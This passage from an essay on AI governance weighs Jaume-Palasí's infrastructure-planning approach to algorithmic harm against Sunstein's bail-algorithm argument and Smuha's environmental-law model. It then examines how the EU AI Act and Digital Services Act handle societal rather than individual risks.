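The most optimistic reply is Cass Sunstein's bail paper in the same journal issue, *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019). Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, argues that people can measure and correct bias in an algorithm. He relies on research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared judges with an algorithm that used the same data.

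In his summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Sunstein reports that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with as many people in jail as now. Or it could keep crime at its current level and jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people, with 40.8 per cent fewer Black defendants and 44.6 per cent fewer Hispanic defendants jailed. The researchers could also cap the detention rate for Black and Hispanic defendants and measure the effect on crime. Lowering that rate from 29 to 28.5 per cent made almost no difference. Sunstein concludes that algorithms make such trade-offs unusually visible.

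This weakens Jaume-Palasí's claim that people assess AI one individual at a time. A detention rate describes a group, so it doesn't appear in any single defendant's file. Rerunning an algorithm with a new limit is also much easier than having a few hundred judges decide their cases again under that limit.

*The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) restates the argument and adds that the algorithm is "not at all noisy", meaning roughly that it treats the same facts the same way every time. This is mostly an advantage for a defendant. But different judges make different mistakes, while an error in shared software recurs in every court that uses it. That kind of risk is easier to see across many cases than in one defendant's case.

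Sunstein admits that he has only "scratched the surface" of discrimination, and bail is a favourable example because the groups are familiar and a court knows whether a defendant it released turned up for trial. Burglary forecasts are harder to check. An auditor could compare the forecasts for Northside and Southside with the following year's reports, find them accurate, and never learn of the 60 burglaries in Southside that nobody reported.

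## What would she use instead, and who has taken up the idea?

Jaume-Palasí's alternative comes from spatial planning, the work of deciding where a region's roads, railways and power lines should go. In IDEES she argues that European governments already judge this kind of infrastructure by its effects on society, and that their principles are "very much applicable to algorithmic systems". For example, a planner routing a motorway has to consider both whose land it takes and whether shops in a bypassed town might lose their customers, even though nobody in the town has a right to passing trade.

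She knows that the planners of the 1930s were overconfident, and says that by the 1970s climate change and sustainability were testing the limits of planning. The principles she wants to borrow date from after that.

### Two planning documents

She relies on two documents from around the turn of the century. One is the European Commission's *European Spatial Development Perspective* (1999), which the EU's planning ministers agreed on in Potsdam. The ministers wanted every region to pursue three goals together: economic and social cohesion, care of natural resources and cultural heritage, and more balanced competitiveness. They gave the EU no new powers to enforce these goals.

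The drafters looked at Europe as a whole. They found that the area containing London, Paris, Milan, Munich and Hamburg covered 20 per cent of the EU's territory but produced half of its GDP, which no resident's complaint would have revealed. They also found that GDP per head in the 25 richest regions was 2.7 times that of the 25 poorest in 1986 and 2.4 times in 1996, so the gap was closing. But within most member states, the gap between regions was growing. Whether Europe was becoming more balanced therefore depended on which regions were compared, and anyone who asks whether an AI system has "balanced" effects will also have to choose what to compare.

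The other document is the Council of Europe's *Guiding principles for sustainable spatial development of the European Continent* (2002). Planning ministers adopted the principles in Hanover in 2000, and the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, recommended them to its member states two years later. The aim was for people in all those states to reach an acceptable standard of living. The ministers also warned that technological development should not "level down cultural identities", and Jaume-Palasí has the same worry about cables, bridges and software.

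The principles aren't legally binding, so she exaggerates when she writes that European norms "fully" account for the social impact of infrastructure. She also says that the planning approach differs fundamentally from the individual rights approach, but the ministers in Hanover presented their principles as stressing "the territorial dimension of human rights and democracy". They seem to have seen planning as a way to give people the conditions they need to use their rights, which is the more defensible version of her view.

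### The eight criteria

Jaume-Palasí lists eight criteria for assessing an algorithmic system. In paraphrase, it should help to:

- balance social, economic, ecological and cultural conditions, including differences between regions
- protect diversity
- give people stable and continuous access to public services, so that they have fair opportunities
- maintain a balanced economy with a wide range of something, perhaps jobs or industries (the English text breaks off mid-phrase)
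- preserve cultures and let them develop
- be sustainable and respect nature
- meet the needs of defence and civil protection
- secure the conditions for social cohesion.

She gives no source for the list. It looks a lot like the principles in section 2 of Germany's federal planning act, the Raumordnungsgesetz, which also include defence and civil protection. That would explain why a list for judging software includes defence. Under the German act, authorities must take the principles into account when making a decision, but may give some less weight than others. This seems the right way to use Jaume-Palasí's list too, since eight criteria this broad are bound to conflict. They work better as things an official has to consider and answer for than as a pass-or-fail test.

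### The tunnel and the soap dispenser

The essay uses the example of a tunnel to show how a technical standard can exclude people. If the ceiling is too low for buses, people who can afford only public transport can't get through. Jaume-Palasí then asks what other way the authorities have provided to get from one end to the other.

Her other example is an automatic soap dispenser that doesn't respond to darker skin because it uses near-infrared light, which detects dark skin poorly. The developers and testers had lighter skin, so they didn't notice the problem for a long time.

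In both cases the rule is a measurement, such as the height of a ceiling or the amount of light a sensor needs, with no reference to income or race. Jaume-Palasí says both standards rest on unstated assumptions about what people are like and how they live.

But the tunnel supports her argument much better than the soap dispenser does. Someone who holds out a hand and gets no soap knows it at once, and can watch the next person get some. A company could find the fault through ordinary bias testing, by trying the dispenser on a more varied group of people. The tunnel also affects people who never try to use it. They may stop applying for jobs on the other side, and a shop there may close for lack of customers. Testing the tunnel on more people wouldn't reveal these effects, and the engineer can't fix them by adjusting a sensor.

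### Checking identities for unemployment benefit

An American case that Jaume-Palasí doesn't discuss shows how her criteria might work in practice. Several states hired ID.me, a private company, to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefit, partly by comparing a selfie with the photo on an official document. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) reports that the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40 per cent in the three weeks after ID.me was introduced. Officials presumed that some of those no longer receiving benefits were fraudsters, but it is unclear how many were entitled to the money.

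Applying the criterion of stable access to public services requires that missing number. Suppose 100,000 people had been receiving benefits and 40,000 stopped. If nine in ten of those 40,000 were fraudsters, 4,000 people wrongly lost their income. If half were, 20,000 did. The agency can't use the software to find out which figure is closer, because the software's accuracy is in doubt. It could have caseworkers investigate a few hundred of the 40,000, chosen at random, which would be slow but would give a decent estimate.

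In the planning documents, protecting diversity mostly concerns regions and cultures. For a benefits system, it would have to concern the variety of people who make claims. An assessor could list what a claimant needs to get through the check, such as a camera, a decent internet connection and a current identity document, and then ask who lacks them. With little change, Jaume-Palasí's question about the tunnel becomes whether there is an office nearby where a clerk will look at the claimant's passport. The assessor could also compare error rates by skin colour, but only if the agency recorded it, and many claimants might reasonably refuse to disclose it. The figures would also omit people who gave up before applying.

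Social cohesion is the criterion that goes furthest beyond individual rights. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* counts among the societal harms the time that the public spends on hold, greater inequality and a loss of trust in public services. An hour on hold hardly violates anyone's rights, but if 100,000 people each spent an hour on hold, the total would be about 50 years of full-time work. The hours are easy to count, but harm to trust is much harder to measure, because a survey could show that trust had fallen without showing whether the software, the recession or the local governor had caused the fall.

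The criteria also conflict. A looser check would let through more genuine claimants but also more fraud, and taxpayers who read about the fraud might become less willing to pay for benefits. Either improving or restricting access could therefore damage cohesion. Jaume-Palasí doesn't rank her criteria or say who should decide between them. Courts have the same difficulty when rights conflict, but they have developed rules over decades about when one interest may outweigh another. Her approach would need similar rules, or at least an official whom the public could hold responsible for the choice.

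### Smuha's model from environmental law

Smuha says more about who should decide. She noticed that the harms AI does to society resemble pollution. Pollution from one city can affect people in another country, and one factory's emissions may be fairly harmless until a hundred other factories add theirs. The damage can also take years to appear. For these reasons, European law doesn't leave protecting the environment to whoever is able and willing to sue. Smuha adapted three mechanisms from environmental law for AI.

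One alternative is public oversight, including compulsory impact assessments. A public authority that wanted to use AI in its decisions would have to assess the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before it designed or bought the system. It would publish the assessment for public comment. After launch, it would evaluate the system regularly and let independent auditors examine it. An agency thinking of hiring ID.me would have heard from claimants' groups before it signed the contract.

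Smuha next proposes public monitoring. The EU's environment agency collects independent information about the environment, and she suggests that a new or existing body do the same for AI's effects on society. This would help with cumulative harms, which an assessment of a single system is likely to miss. She admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but thinks researchers can break it into more concrete parts, as the World Justice Project does in its index of countries. That seems plausible for courts and elections, but perhaps less so for a city's cohesion.

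She also wants procedural rights that people can use without proving they were harmed. Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, comment on environmental decisions, and challenge decisions that break the rules. With equivalent rights for AI, someone who had never claimed unemployment benefit could challenge an agency that skipped its impact assessment. Smuha would consider extending these rights to private systems that have become part of public life, such as social media. The environmental version hasn't worked perfectly, though, and in 2017 the UN committee that oversees the convention found that the EU wasn't fully meeting its obligations on access to justice.

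The two proposals complement each other well. Jaume-Palasí gives assessors a broader list of things to look for, including the economy and culture, while Smuha explains who would carry out the assessment and what the public could do if it were done badly. Smuha's proposal is much closer to something a parliament could pass.

### Who has cited the essay?

Smuha's article appeared two years after Jaume-Palasí's essay, but Smuha's long reference list doesn't include it. Smuha makes a parallel argument, and nothing suggests that she got the idea from Jaume-Palasí.

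Searches of the web and of paper databases turn up very little trace of the 2019 essay in later scholarship. A bibliography at Syracuse University lists it without discussion, and Antonio Vetro' shared it without comment on a mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic University of Turin. A citation index might contain papers that these searches missed, but on this evidence there is no reason to credit the essay with any influence.

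Others have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. Ricaurte Quijano (2025), in *Algorithmic assemblages of power*, argues that the debate about AI harm focuses too much on biased data and biased systems. She wants it to cover three scales: the world order, countries and institutions, and individuals and communities. She doesn't cite Jaume-Palasí either. Her main example is Walter Ferguson, a calypso singer from Costa Rica, who sang about losing his pension after a computer led officials to think he had "a lot of money and property".

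Ferguson's case is awkward for a systemic argument. He knew that the computer had harmed him and how, so this wasn't the unnoticed harm that Smuha describes. He needed a way to get the decision reversed, and an ordinary right of appeal might have been enough. Ricaurte Quijano blames larger inequalities of power, which may well explain why Ferguson had no effective appeal. But unlike Jaume-Palasí, she puts human rights at the centre of her solution.

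### The EU's AI Act

European law has moved some way beyond its focus on the individual since 2021. That year, Smuha welcomed the public supervision of high-risk systems in the Commission's first proposal for an AI Act, but objected that the risk assessments would stay private and that citizens would have no right to complain to the supervisor. Lawmakers partly fixed this in the Act they adopted in 2024. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the national authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, without having to show that they were harmed. This is weaker than a right to go to court, but close in spirit to what Smuha wanted.

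The Act also introduced a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and companies that provide public services must carry one out before they use most kinds of high-risk system. Banks that use AI to score people's credit and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must do the same. They all have to identify the people and groups likely to be affected, describe the risks of harm to them, and plan what to do if something goes wrong. Including groups is an improvement on looking only at individuals, but the assessment doesn't explicitly cover society as a whole. An agency could complete it conscientiously without asking whether its software was undermining trust in the welfare system, and would have no duty to invite comments from the public. Oddly, the Act exempts from this requirement systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of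 water and electricity.

Two systems that matter to this debate might escape the assessment anyway. The Act's list of high-risk police systems covers ones that assess individual people, so a burglary forecast for a few streets, like those of Precobs, probably falls outside it. Jaume-Palasí complained about much the same gap in data protection law. An identity check like ID.me's might also escape, because the biometrics part of the list leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. A lawyer could still argue that the check helps decide who receives benefits, which another part covers.

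Under the 2024 text, the duty to carry out these assessments starts on 2 August 2026. It may start later, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

The Act's rules on systemic risk go further beyond the individual, because they define such risk to include foreseeable damage to "society as a whole". They apply to the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Under the 2024 timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

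In practice the focus is on disasters. The July 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a company could in theory study what happens when most employers in a region screen applicants with its model, but it would probably examine the weapons risks first.

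### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act of 2022 is closer to what Jaume-Palasí had in mind, perhaps because it deals with social media, her clearest example of immaterial infrastructure. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks from their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. The assessment must cover elections, public debate, public security and public health as well as individual rights. The companies must then reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on the results. Approved researchers can request data to study the risks.

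So a company has to consider how its ranking of posts affects an election, even if every post is lawful and no user has complained. Jaume-Palasí's criticism of rights-based assessment applies much less to this law than to the AI Act's impact assessment. The law's central terms are still fairly loose. Smuha noted that the draft referred to "societal harm" and "societal risks" without defining them precisely, which leaves companies much room to interpret their own duties.

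Each company also examines only its own service. To make up for this, a board of national regulators works with the Commission on a yearly report about the most prominent risks across all the large platforms. This is the closest either law comes to the monitoring body that Smuha proposed, but it doesn't cover the software that employers use to rank job applications or governments use to pay benefits.
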